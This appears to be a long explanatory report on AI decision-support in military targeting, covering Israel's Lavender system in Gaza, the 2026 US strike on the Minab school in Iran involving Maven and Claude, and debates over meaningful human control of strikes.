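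In the example, the lower limit means that the force gives up strikes on 540 real militants at home and has to find them elsewhere or leave them alone. The real limit fell to five for a time, and B. said that if the whole family was at home, "we couldn't bomb it." Commanders later raised the limit again. Other forces have set much lower limits. A US general who helped run the air war against the Islamic State said that the limit for a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero, and that he himself needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

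Some real strikes closely fit the third kind of harm. On December 2, 2023, the military bombed part of Shuja'iya, near Gaza City, to kill the Hamas battalion commander Wisam Farhat. B. said officers knew beforehand that more than 100 civilians would die. The Forward recounts another case from the New York Times investigation, in which a strike without warning killed a senior Islamic Jihad commander and 20 members of his extended family, including a baby. Neither account involves a misidentified target.

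Because the military decided to pursue every junior militant, it had more targets than its staff could investigate. It therefore relied on Lavender and shortened the checks. One officer defended this by saying that a junior militant was not worth the time. Automation bias may have made reviewers trust Lavender more, but according to these accounts, their superiors had told them not to look further.

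### What outsiders cannot verify

Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used these tools, or how much it relied on other intelligence. So nobody outside the military can tell which strikes began with a Lavender score, or how many people died from each of the three causes. Even the officers disagree about the timing. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, to save bombs. Another said that the list did not grow to include everyone Lavender had marked until a few weeks into the war, when ground troops had entered Gaza.

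One strike shows how hard it is to know what human approval involved. On October 10, 2023, a bomb hit an apartment building in Gaza City's Sheikh Radwan neighborhood and killed 40 people. Amnesty International found that a Hamas member lived on an upper floor but was not there at the time. Officers may have trusted a misleading phone signal, skipped a last check, or decided that the chance of killing him was worth the risk to everyone else. The strike also may not have involved AI.

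The military's records could settle much of this question. If the officers have described its files accurately, the files record how many civilians each strike was expected to kill. Logs of who opened a file, and for how long, would show whether analysts did the independent examination the rules require.

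## What went wrong in the strike on the Minab school?

Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran, began on February 28, 2026. That morning at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Most of the public evidence points to an old database entry that nobody had corrected, and to commanders who went ahead without having it rechecked. Many people had instead suspected that software picked the school, because the US military was using AI to find targets on a larger scale than ever before. How much AI contributed is still in dispute, partly because the Pentagon has not published its investigation.

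### AI in the opening strikes

Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance while planners prepared the campaign, according to a Washington Post story published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. Anthropic's language model Claude had been part of Maven since late 2024, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Klare also cites a White House count that US forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

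The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. CSIS gives almost the same number for targets that US forces struck in the first 24 hours. US forces are unlikely to have struck exactly the targets Claude suggested, so one figure may be an imprecise restatement of the other.

Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Post's sources say Maven and Claude together turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude helps intelligence officers identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude scans and summarizes documents. All three accounts may be true of different users, but a model that summarizes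 a wrong entry contributes less to a mistake than one that proposes the target.

People still made the formal decisions. A former senior defense official told the Post that approval usually comes from a three-star officer. One of the newspaper's sources said the school building had been an approved target, but nobody has said publicly who approved it. On March 11, Admiral Cooper promised that humans would always make the final decisions. The same day, The New York Times reported that military investigators had found the United States responsible for the strike.

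### From naval base to school

The school's two-story building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, and someone painted a sports field on the asphalt and colored the walls blue and pink. It is unclear when the school opened. The Post dates the wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and found an outdoor play area on Google Earth as early as 2017.

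The building remained in civilian use until the war. A satellite image from December 1, 2025, shows people standing in front of the school and what seems to be fresh paint on the grounds and walls, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026).

The school still had ties to the neighboring base. It was one of more than 30 schools of the same name for children from families close to the Guard or other state institutions, according to the Associated Press (AP) investigation *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Some pupils were children of officers at the base, and others were local children from the city, where most people belong to the Baluch minority.

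### The analyst's note and the warnings

An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times afterward without updating its entry. A US official similarly told the AP that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years ago but that the people who develop targets did not know about it.

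The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the target database, and each entry has an office responsible for keeping it current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the office responsible for the school's entry was probably either the DIA or Central Command's own intelligence staff. According to The New York Times, the data that the DIA sent to Central Command included a code labeling the building as a military target, and officers there used the data to create the coordinates for the strike.

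Insiders disagree on what the planners thought the building was. One of the Post's sources said the US had identified it as a factory, while another knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area.

Old imagery is only part of the explanation. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the wall, the entrances and the play area had been visible from above for at least two years. If that report is right, someone could have recognized the school even in the outdated imagery, as the analyst did that same year. Either nobody checked the imagery for signs of a school, or people trusted the label more than the imagery.

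Three sources told CNN that the platform for developing targets also contained repeated alerts to verify old intelligence again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Senior commanders bypassed the alerts and approved the strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency," in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, CNN's reporter writes (Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). If this is accurate, people with the authority to wait chose not to, even though the system showed that its information was old. In that case, the main problem at Minab was not the loss of dates and sources during condensing, though that is a serious danger in any AI-DSS.

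### The morning of February 28

Bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40 a.m. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran, and hundreds of pupils were probably in the Minab school. Teachers phoned parents and asked them to collect their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing, according to the AP. The exact time of the strike on the school is uncertain. The provincial governor put it at around 10:45, and a satellite image from about 15 minutes earlier shows no damage. But a father who lost two sons told the Post that he reached the school at about 11:20 and was waiting at the door when the first missile hit.

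The attack hit at least five buildings in the compound. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school, though the AP could not establish the number. The New York Times verified a video of a Tomahawk hitting the base next door. The United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran at first. Israel said it had no part in the strike.

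Reported death tolls differ. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gives a figure from UN and Iranian officials. The other counts come from Iranian authorities, state media and the monitoring group Airwars.

| Who counted | Reported by | Dead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minab prosecutor | Crust News | 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and 7 parents |
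| Airwars | The AP | 157 to 168; it identified 157 of them, including 123 children |
| UN and Iranian officials | Livingstone | At least 168, more than 100 of them under 12 |
| Iranian officials | The New York Times | At least 175 |
| Iranian state media | Cohen | 168 children and 14 adults |

Airwars spent months matching names to public information, and its count is close to the prosecutor's. The last figure is probably too high. State media had earlier reported a total of 168 dead, so someone may have mistaken that total for the number of children.

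### Did AI choose the school?

The most direct support for an AI error comes from Klare, who writes that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school had ended up on an "AI-generated target list" without adequate human supervision. But other accounts of the assessment do not mention such a list, and Klare calls AI's role in the strike unclear in the same paragraph.

The people who spoke to reporters in March mostly blamed humans. Investigators had looked at whether AI models or other data-processing programs were at fault, and officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Albergotti's sources said that AI mostly helps the military find unknown or moving targets, whereas a fixed naval base would probably come from a target list that the US has compiled over decades. A former senior official told the Post that it would be surprising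 if the site had not already been on a list. But planners added hundreds of sites in the weeks before the war, and it is unclear whether the school was among them. Officials who had promoted the new tools may also have had reason to play down the tools' role.

According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October that the Pentagon's nearly finished investigation attributes the strike to flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI. This is the best evidence so far that AI contributed. It comes from a later stage of the inquiry than the March statements, although it is a secondhand account of an unpublished document. But no public finding shows that AI selected the school, and "overreliance" describes how people used the software. It could mean, for example, that officers assumed somebody had checked an entry because it ranked high on Maven's list.

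AI could also have contributed by passing on bad data faster. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a legal commentary in Opinio Juris, argues that such systems amplify existing failures, though AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence. If Maven took the school's entry from the DIA's database, it would also have taken the label and ranked the building like any other naval facility. No public account traces the entry through Maven step by step. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, told the Post that supplying current and accurate data had always been the biggest challenge.

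Speed might also have affected whether planners targeted the base in Minab at all. CSIS credits Maven with a tenfold increase in first-day strikes, and without that increase they might have left the base out. But they might have struck it anyway, because Iran's navy was a priority and the city is about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz.

### Too little checking, or too much hurry

Every detailed account includes a failure to check. According to The New York Times, officers at Central Command are responsible for verifying the data the DIA sends them, and intelligence staff are expected to update old data with images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. It is unclear whether anyone requested vetting, the optional check by intelligence agencies. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable,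 The Decoder reports.

More automation might have helped. Albergotti writes that human reviewers normally look over targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if something seems odd, they can request computer vision that compares old and new images. So the software best suited to detecting a new wall would run only after a person suspected a problem. An internet search could also have revealed the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts want software to compare every target with public maps and send mismatches to a person.

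The lack of checking could have come from too few staff or from a decision not to wait. One person told the Post that the volume of data might have overwhelmed the analysts. But the school had stood in the same place for years, so nobody had to decide about it in minutes. At half an hour per target, 63 reviewers could check 1,000 in an eight-hour day. According to The New York Times, the DIA and its sister agency have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the combatant commands. Those analysts had other work and more targets to review than the first day's, but there seem to have been enough of them to do a basic check of the opening targets. That makes CNN's account of a deliberate choice more plausible, though it depends on anonymous sources.

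Other decisions had weakened the checks before the war. Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent mistaken strikes on civilians, and Defense Secretary Hegseth sharply cut it, according to Michigan Public (2026). Wes Bryant, its former branch chief, told the AP that the cuts ended the office's work on updating no-strike lists. ProPublica reports that Trump officials also sidelined a wider plan for avoiding civilian deaths. These cuts may have removed a chance to catch the mistake, but they could not have caused the wrong entry, because the school had been separate from the base for about nine years when Hegseth took office. Bryant said the lists were already known to be out of date.

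The US military has made very similar mistakes without AI. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The resulting air strike killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site, according to The New York Times. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) compares Minab to US strikes on an Afghan medical facility in 2015 and on misidentified people in 2021, which the government called a tragic incident and a tragic mistake.

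The evidence is therefore strong that the data was stale and the checking inadequate, and fairly good that commanders chose speed over another check. AI may well have made that choice easier by producing so many targets at once. The idea that an algorithm mistook the school for a military building has the least support.

### Where a person could have stopped the strike

People had at least six chances to prevent the strike, beginning seven years before it.

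| When | Who | What that person needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | The analyst who noticed the school | A way to correct the target database itself |
| Later reviews | Staff responsible for the entry | The analyst's note, or a reason to look for changes in the picture |
| Arrival at Central Command | Intelligence officers there | The date of the evidence and a recent satellite image |
| Approval | The commander and the military lawyer | The warning about old data, and evidence of what the building had become |
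| Last 24 to 48 hours | Human reviewers | Old and new images side by side |
| Morning of the strike | Officers running the operation | A current view of the schoolyard |

The first chance would probably have taken the least effort, because an analyst had already made the right judgment. A link between two databases, or a phone call to the office responsible for the entry, might have been enough. At Uruzgan, too, someone had correct information that never reached the commander.

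By the morning of the strike, few checks remained that could have caught the error. Sailors who fire a Tomahawk work from coordinates and cannot see the target, unlike a pilot over a fuel depot, who might notice a convoy at the gate. To stop the strike, someone with the authority to cancel it would have had to be watching the site from above.

The commander's position is harder to judge. If CNN's sources are right, the system contained a warning that should have been reason enough to wait. But a general alert about old data is easy to dismiss when many targets have one and most are still correctly listed in the database. A note that the building now had a painted sports field would have been much harder to ignore, but it would have required evidence from outside the target database, such as a new image or a public map.

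### The investigation and the September hearing

Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment indicated that the US was responsible, according to Cohen. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation, which included interviews with everyone involved, from the planners to those who carried out the strike. A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted findings in April. Central Command has held them since.

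Cohen's sources said in July that leaders never ordered the usual third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that stage. The sources also said that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see the interviews. Commanders who were still striking Iran therefore could not use the interviews to avoid similar mistakes. The Patriot crews of 2003 had the same problem, because the Army knew how their system failed but had not told them.

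Hegseth said in June that the Pentagon would release its report "when the appropriate time is right." The AP notes that after a US strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month. Senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over the investigation (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). In July lawmakers again demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Trump told Fox News that month that it was "possible" that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces had led to the strike, but he doubted that any report could be conclusive.

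In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called for a congressional hearing on how the military tells civilians from combatants, including AI's role in determining targets. Oliverio reports that witnesses told Congress at a hearing on September 16 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The Minab strike supports their point, whatever part Maven played, because the target had reportedly gone through the approval process.

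The same month, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. It described the school as "clearly identifiable" and said the failure to update the database went beyond negligence. The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible, according to Crust News.

In mid-October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the Pentagon's own report until at least after the November 3 midterm elections. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) also covered the delay. The Pentagon does not appear to have released the report since then.

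## What makes human control meaningful, and must a person approve every strike?

The target in Minab had reportedly gone through the approval process, and one Israeli officer said he spent about 20 seconds approving each target in Gaza. Critics say such approvals lack meaningful human control. The phrase has no agreed definition, but it is meant to distinguish people who can affect a strike from people who are only present when it happens.

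### Where the phrase comes from

In March 2013 a British defense minister promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons and the law, thought the promise was too vague. Even when a weapon picks its own targets, a person launches it and sets some of its limits, so in a loose sense every weapon is under human control. A British military paper from 2011 had also described letting a drone fire without human approval as a small technical step, and entirely legal if the drone could apply the law of war. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) therefore asked Britain to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks."

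Article 36 set out three requirements. The operator and the planners need information about the target area, the mission's aims, the weapon's effects and why each item is on the target list. The operator must start the attack with a deliberate action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. Article 36 was writing about autonomous weapons, but the need to know why something has become a target applies equally to an AI-DSS.

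The idea spread quickly. Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, told the Human Rights Council that people should keep "meaningful control over weapons of war," according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. That November, Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) asked the treaty's member states to work out at what point human control stops being meaningful.

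As more people used the phrase "meaningful human control," they often dropped the words "over individual attacks." UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out that the shorter phrase could mean control over a weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack. Under the first meaning, a government could say it controls a weapon because engineers tested it and an officer can switch it off, even if nobody looks at any of the targets.

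### The usual conditions

*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) compares four proposed definitions of meaningful human control. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which campaigns for limits on military robots, published one in 2014. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published another in 2015. Article 36 revised its own list in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, a paper by its managing partner, Moyes (2016). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) offered the fourth in 2017.

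| Condition | What it means for someone approving a strike | Who lists it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of the target and context | Knowing what the building is and who is near it | All four |
| Understanding of the system | Knowing what the software can do and where it fails | CNAS, Article 36, ICRC |
| Time | Having long enough to think about this target | ICRAC, Article 36 |
| Authority to refuse | Being able to say no without punishment | Nobody explicitly |
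| Ability to stop | Being able to call off the attack after approving it | ICRAC, Article 36, ICRC |
| Responsibility | Having to answer for the result | Article 36 |

The authority to refuse a strike is probably missing because it seems obvious. ICRAC wants the person to deliberate on whether the attack is necessary and appropriate, which would be pointless if they had to approve it. But a reviewer may have this authority only on paper, for example when a superior expects a full target list by noon.

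DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, objects to requiring that a person be able to stop a weapon. At least 30 countries use defensive weapons that may fire before anyone can intervene, and he thinks a definition that condemns all of them is too strict. He proposes that control is generally meaningful if a person can understand and shape a system's outcomes. He gives the example of an analyst who asks an AI tool for ten priority targets. He argues that even if she words the request with great care, her control is an illusion if not even the developers understand how the tool makes its list.

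His test is looser than the others, which he sees as an advantage. He compares it to the "reasonable person" standard in negligence law, which courts apply case by case. But courts publish their decisions, while armed forces rarely publish how they approved a strike, so his test may stay vague.

Whether "control" is the right word is also disputed. Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, contrasts control with judgment. An officer who can press "reject" has some control over the attack, but judgment also requires the ability to work out whether the target is lawful. Villar argues that ready-made target profiles deprive officers of the context they need to do this, so their approval becomes a "nominal input." This describes the officer who spends eight seconds on each of forty buildings well. It seems too strong a claim about all such software, since a profile can link to the original images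 and an officer may have an hour to study them. Briefs written by human staff also leave out context.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their actions. In that theory, responsible people decide in a way that responds to reasons and is truly their own. Someone whose agoraphobia keeps them indoors while a stranger outside needs rescuing sees the reason to help but can't act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same idea to a whole system of people, software and weapons.

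Their first condition is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts those reasons depend on. Tracking is partly a matter of how the system would have responded in other circumstances. If there were children at the target, the system would have to detect them, and the attack would have to change accordingly. If there were none, it would have to report none. A good record so far is not enough. They give the example of software that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs almost perfectly, but did it by detecting snow in the background, so it would have misclassified a husky in the snow.

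The second condition, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and realizes that others may rightly blame them for those effects. This person need not be the one who acts last. For example, we trace responsibility for a drunk driver's crash back to the decision to drink, even though the driver may have been incapable of driving safely by then.

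The same person has to understand both the weapon's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume the commander is responsible for its use, and a commander who accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. None of them meets the condition, even though they all mean well.

### An officer with thirty targets

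A hypothetical officer has two hours to review 30 buildings that an AI decision-support system has proposed as targets, or four minutes for each. For every building, she sees a label, a confidence score and a satellite image from this week, and she can open the underlying reports. She can reject any building, she can call off a strike until the aircraft releases its bomb, and a log records her name.

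In entry 17, the software labeled a bakery's flour warehouse a "weapons store" because trucks arrive there between two and four in the morning, as they did at most of the weapons stores in its training data.

The officer does fairly well by the usual conditions for meaningful control. She has recent information, some time, the power to refuse, a way to stop the attack and responsibility for the outcome. Her one clear weakness is that she doesn't know how much the label depends on the trucks. If the army has sent her on a general course about the software, it might count her as meeting the requirement to understand it too.

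Tracking shows the problem more directly. The software would have listed the building even if it were a bakery, because it relies on the night deliveries in the same way as the snow in the earlier example. But the officer is part of the system too, and she could catch the error by opening the reports and noticing flour sacks in a photograph. The army could test whether officers do this by adding 50 known bakeries and dairies to practice lists and counting how many the officers approve.

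Tracing fails as well. The engineers know about the trucks but assume officers check every label. The officer knows she will answer for a mistake, but she assumes the label came from intercepted calls. If her screen showed "main evidence: night deliveries," she would know where the label came from.

Suppose that entry 17 really is a weapons store, that 14 civilians live above it, and that the rules accept up to 15 civilian deaths. The software has applied the commanders' reasons correctly, and the commanders know what it does and accept responsibility. Both conditions for meaningful human control can therefore be met even though the strike kills the civilians. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this consequence, saying that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack is in control of it and is culpable for that reason. Meaningful human control would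 therefore not have prevented deaths in Gaza that resulted from permissive rules.

Their account also doesn't specify which reasons are "relevant," or whose reasons count. Everyone agrees that the software should spare a bakery, but people who disagree about whether to bomb a bridge that carries both tanks and ambulances will also disagree about whether a system that bombs it tracks the right reasons.

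### Dignity, responsibility and mercy

Some people oppose autonomous weapons because they think machines can't tell civilians from fighters well enough. That objection weakens as software improves. Other arguments would still apply to a machine that made no mistakes.

According to the argument from dignity, killing is so grave that another human being should consider the person who will die. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) describes the power to make life-and-death decisions as one that only humans have held until now. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) adds that a computer processing an image of a street compares pixels with patterns it has learned and does not see a child or a broom.

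Many ordinary weapons fail this test, since an artillery shell or a landmine kills people whom nobody considered individually. The argument from dignity supports careful human thought about a target, but it gives little support to a hurried approval, because an officer who presses "approve" after eight seconds has barely considered the family the strike kills. Someone who lives near a target might also prefer software that is wrong once in a hundred strikes to a thoughtful officer who is wrong once in twenty.

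The argument from responsibility is that some decisions require a moral judgment, which someone has to make and answer for. The group Article 36 points out that the law forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, but that nobody can calculate where "excessive" begins. The group also argues that the rules of war have force because people who could break them choose to comply.

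A critic could reply that civilians care whether an attacker obeys the rules and don't care whether he was free to break them. A person can also be responsible for harm because of an earlier decision, as a drunk driver is. A commander who sends out a weapon knowing how it behaves can answer for what it does. So this argument requires an informed and accountable person somewhere in the process, but not necessarily at the last step.

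Mercy is different because it goes beyond what the rules require. A sniper may lawfully shoot an enemy soldier who is washing at a stream, but may decide not to. Software instructed to attack every lawful target would not spare him. But a person who is free to show mercy can also act out of fear or revenge. Mercy also usually depends on seeing the other person, which an officer working from a list of coordinates cannot do. Even knowing who is in a building may not lead to mercy, since another Israeli officer described approving bombings when he knew that a family was at home. The argument from mercy is much stronger for a soldier at close range than for an officer approving a planned air strike.

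### The moral crumple zone

Requiring a person's approval can also leave someone who had little control to take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator of a complex automated system may absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the system's reputation and the people who designed and managed it.

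One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in one of the tanks, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although the plant's managers had ignored a recurring fault in the pipes and its designers had left the operators without the information they needed. Elish argues that the operators' mistakes drew attention away from everyone else's.

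DiNapoli finds the same pattern in the 2017 collision of the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* with an oil tanker near Singapore, which killed ten sailors. Steering control had passed to another station on the bridge without the crew realizing it. The Navy blamed complacency and overconfidence and charged the captain with homicide. Federal accident investigators later found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. Nobody who developed or installed the system is known to have faced consequences.

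An officer who approves AI-generated targets could easily end up in the same position. If entry 17 turns out to be a bakery, the log shows her name and when she approved it, but not the engineers' choice of training data or the commander's demand for 30 targets in two hours. To assign responsibility fairly, a force would have to record those decisions too.

The operator doesn't always become the crumple zone that takes the blame for a system's failure. Nobody has said publicly who approved the target in the Minab strike, so the public has no operator to blame. Secrecy can protect the approver as well as the people who built and ran the system.

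### Missile defense and the need for speed

The clearest case against approving every strike is missile defense. The US Army's C-RAM system detects incoming rockets and mortar rounds and fires hundreds of 20-millimeter shells at them. An operator may have to authorize the shot, but has very little time. A rocket flying at 300 meters per second from a launcher three kilometers away lands in ten seconds. If the radar needs two seconds to detect it and the gun must start firing four seconds before impact, the operator has four seconds to decide. A former C-RAM operator said that authorizing shots this way approaches the limit of human reactions.

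The argument succeeds in this case. The operator can add almost nothing in four seconds, the target is a rocket, not a person, and hesitation may kill people on the base. The remaining danger is to friendly aircraft, as the Patriot shootdowns in 2003 showed. Commanders can reduce it by choosing where the gun points, when it is switched on and who may fly nearby.

None of this applies to a planned attack on a building. A fuel depot will still be there tomorrow, and staff already spend about three days preparing an air strike. If they have only seconds for each building, it is usually because someone decided to strike many at once. The school in Minab had been separate from the naval base for about ten years. A missile launcher that has just driven out of a tunnel is an intermediate case, because its crew may leave or fire within minutes. That is a reason to have someone ready to decide quickly,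 with the evidence already on the screen.

In a *Foreign Affairs* article that DiNapoli discusses, Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter make a broader argument about speed, that people will have neither the time nor the mental capacity to assess the data independently of the machine. DiNapoli answers that a conductor doesn't have to play every instrument to control an orchestra. This is true, but a conductor can hear a wrong note, whereas an officer who can't tell a weapons store from a bakery wouldn't notice if the machine confused the two.

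### Human error

In 2009 Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long firefight in the Afghan mountains. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated enemy fighters in the same direction, so he gave permission to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Experienced people with good information can make such mistakes, so requiring their approval may seem wrong once software makes fewer.

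Ramos nevertheless wants people to keep the decision. He thinks AI that pointed out contradictions might have helped him that day, and he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. But he argues that AI can never judge an urban street, however much data and computing power it has. This prediction is the weakest part of his case, because a rule based on what software can't do may become obsolete as soon as the software improves.

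A better reply holds even if the software is more accurate than the officer. When the officer can only accept or refuse the software's proposals, the choice is between the software alone and the software with a check, and the check cannot add a wrong strike. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. The officer refuses 20 of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 95 of the 950 right ones. The officer's judgment is poor, but the number of wrong strikes still falls from 50 to 30.

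The check also rejects 95 sound targets. If they are buildings, staff can look at them again and perhaps strike them the next day. A ship's officer who wrongly rejected incoming missiles at the same rate would let one in ten through. So human error is a serious argument against requiring human approval in missile defense, but a much weaker one in planned attacks. The calculation assumes that analysts don't become careless because they expect the officer to catch their mistakes. It also assumes that the check removes some errors, which depends on how much time and evidence the reviewer has.

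### Rivals and jamming

Elbaum and Panter also write that competition between states pushes only toward faster automation, because a country that waits for human approval might lose to one that doesn't. DiNapoli replies that the same reasoning would count against every restraint in war, including the ban on chemical weapons. He is right that this disadvantage doesn't settle whether to require human approval, but it may still be real, and its size depends on the kind of attack.

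Waiting for a person to approve each shot would be very dangerous when defending against missiles, which is why armed forces already let machines fire at them. A planned strike takes days to prepare, so an extra half hour of checking gives an enemy little advantage. A force that wants to strike more targets can train more reviewers.

Jamming is a harder problem, because a drone that needs a person's approval at the last moment is useless if the enemy cuts its radio link, which happens constantly in Ukraine. One solution is to get approval earlier. A pilot can pick out a particular tank on the screen while the link still works, and the drone can follow that tank for the last kilometer by itself, so a person has still chosen the target. Letting a drone find and select its own target gives up much more human control, and jamming alone doesn't make that necessary.

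### Control through earlier choices

The drone that follows a chosen tank raises the question of how early a person can decide on a strike. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven contrast two answers. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argues that commanders keep control of an autonomous weapon if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before sending it out, even if nobody takes part in the attack itself. The philosopher Peter Asaro wants a person to decide close to the time of each attack. Article 36 likewise calls for people to weigh the legal and moral questions in every attack.

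Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control doesn't require a person at the last step. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because a commander would have to judge, among other things, how accurate the weapon is, whether it can comply with the law where it will be used, how likely the enemy is to hack it, and how well its operators are trained, and an order to consider all this doesn't give the commander the knowledge to do it.

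DiNapoli divides human control among the people who design and test a system, those who operate it and those who oversee it, and argues that less control at one stage requires more at another. But more control at one stage can only partly make up for less at another. Testing can show how well software recognizes a launcher, for example, but not who is inside a particular house on a given night.

When a person approves a type of target in advance, how much control they have depends on what might fit the description when the weapon acts. A ship's captain could authorize a gun to fire, for the next half hour, at anything that flies toward the ship at over 900 kilometers per hour and less than 50 meters above the water. Almost nothing but a missile fits that description, and the captain can warn friendly pilots to stay away. But suppose a commander authorizes drones to attack any truck that leaves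 a certain district at night during the next month. Some of those trucks will be carrying weapons, but others may belong to bakers or aid workers, and the commander can't know which when giving the order.

The ICRC's proposal reflects this with limits on targets, area, duration and movement. In 2013 Article 36 also described how operators of anti-missile systems could keep control by understanding the sensor and limiting where and how long it works. It accepted that one attack may include several objects, but held that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need their own timely consideration.

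Most planned attacks on people and buildings need a person's approval. A family may move into a building after planners choose it as a target, so someone should look at recent evidence shortly before the strike and have the power to refuse. That is a good reason to require approval for each of these attacks, though not for each shot at an incoming rocket.

Approval is also a poor substitute for control over earlier choices. Before the officer sees entry 17, someone has chosen the training data, the score that puts a building on the list, and the number of civilian deaths the rules allow. In Gaza, the commanders who set the limit on civilian deaths may have affected more lives than the officers who approved the names.

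### What people in nine countries think

In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 internet users how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"), with 4 as the midpoint. The survey covered 1,000 people each in the United States, China, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. These are the averages in four of the countries.

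| Use of AI | UK | US | Germany | Taiwan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.33 | 5.40 |
| Recommend safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.10 | 5.33 |
| Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.99 | 4.91 | 5.36 |
| Identify potential targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 4.85 | 4.92 | 5.38 |
| Suggest attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.83 | 4.80 | 5.28 |
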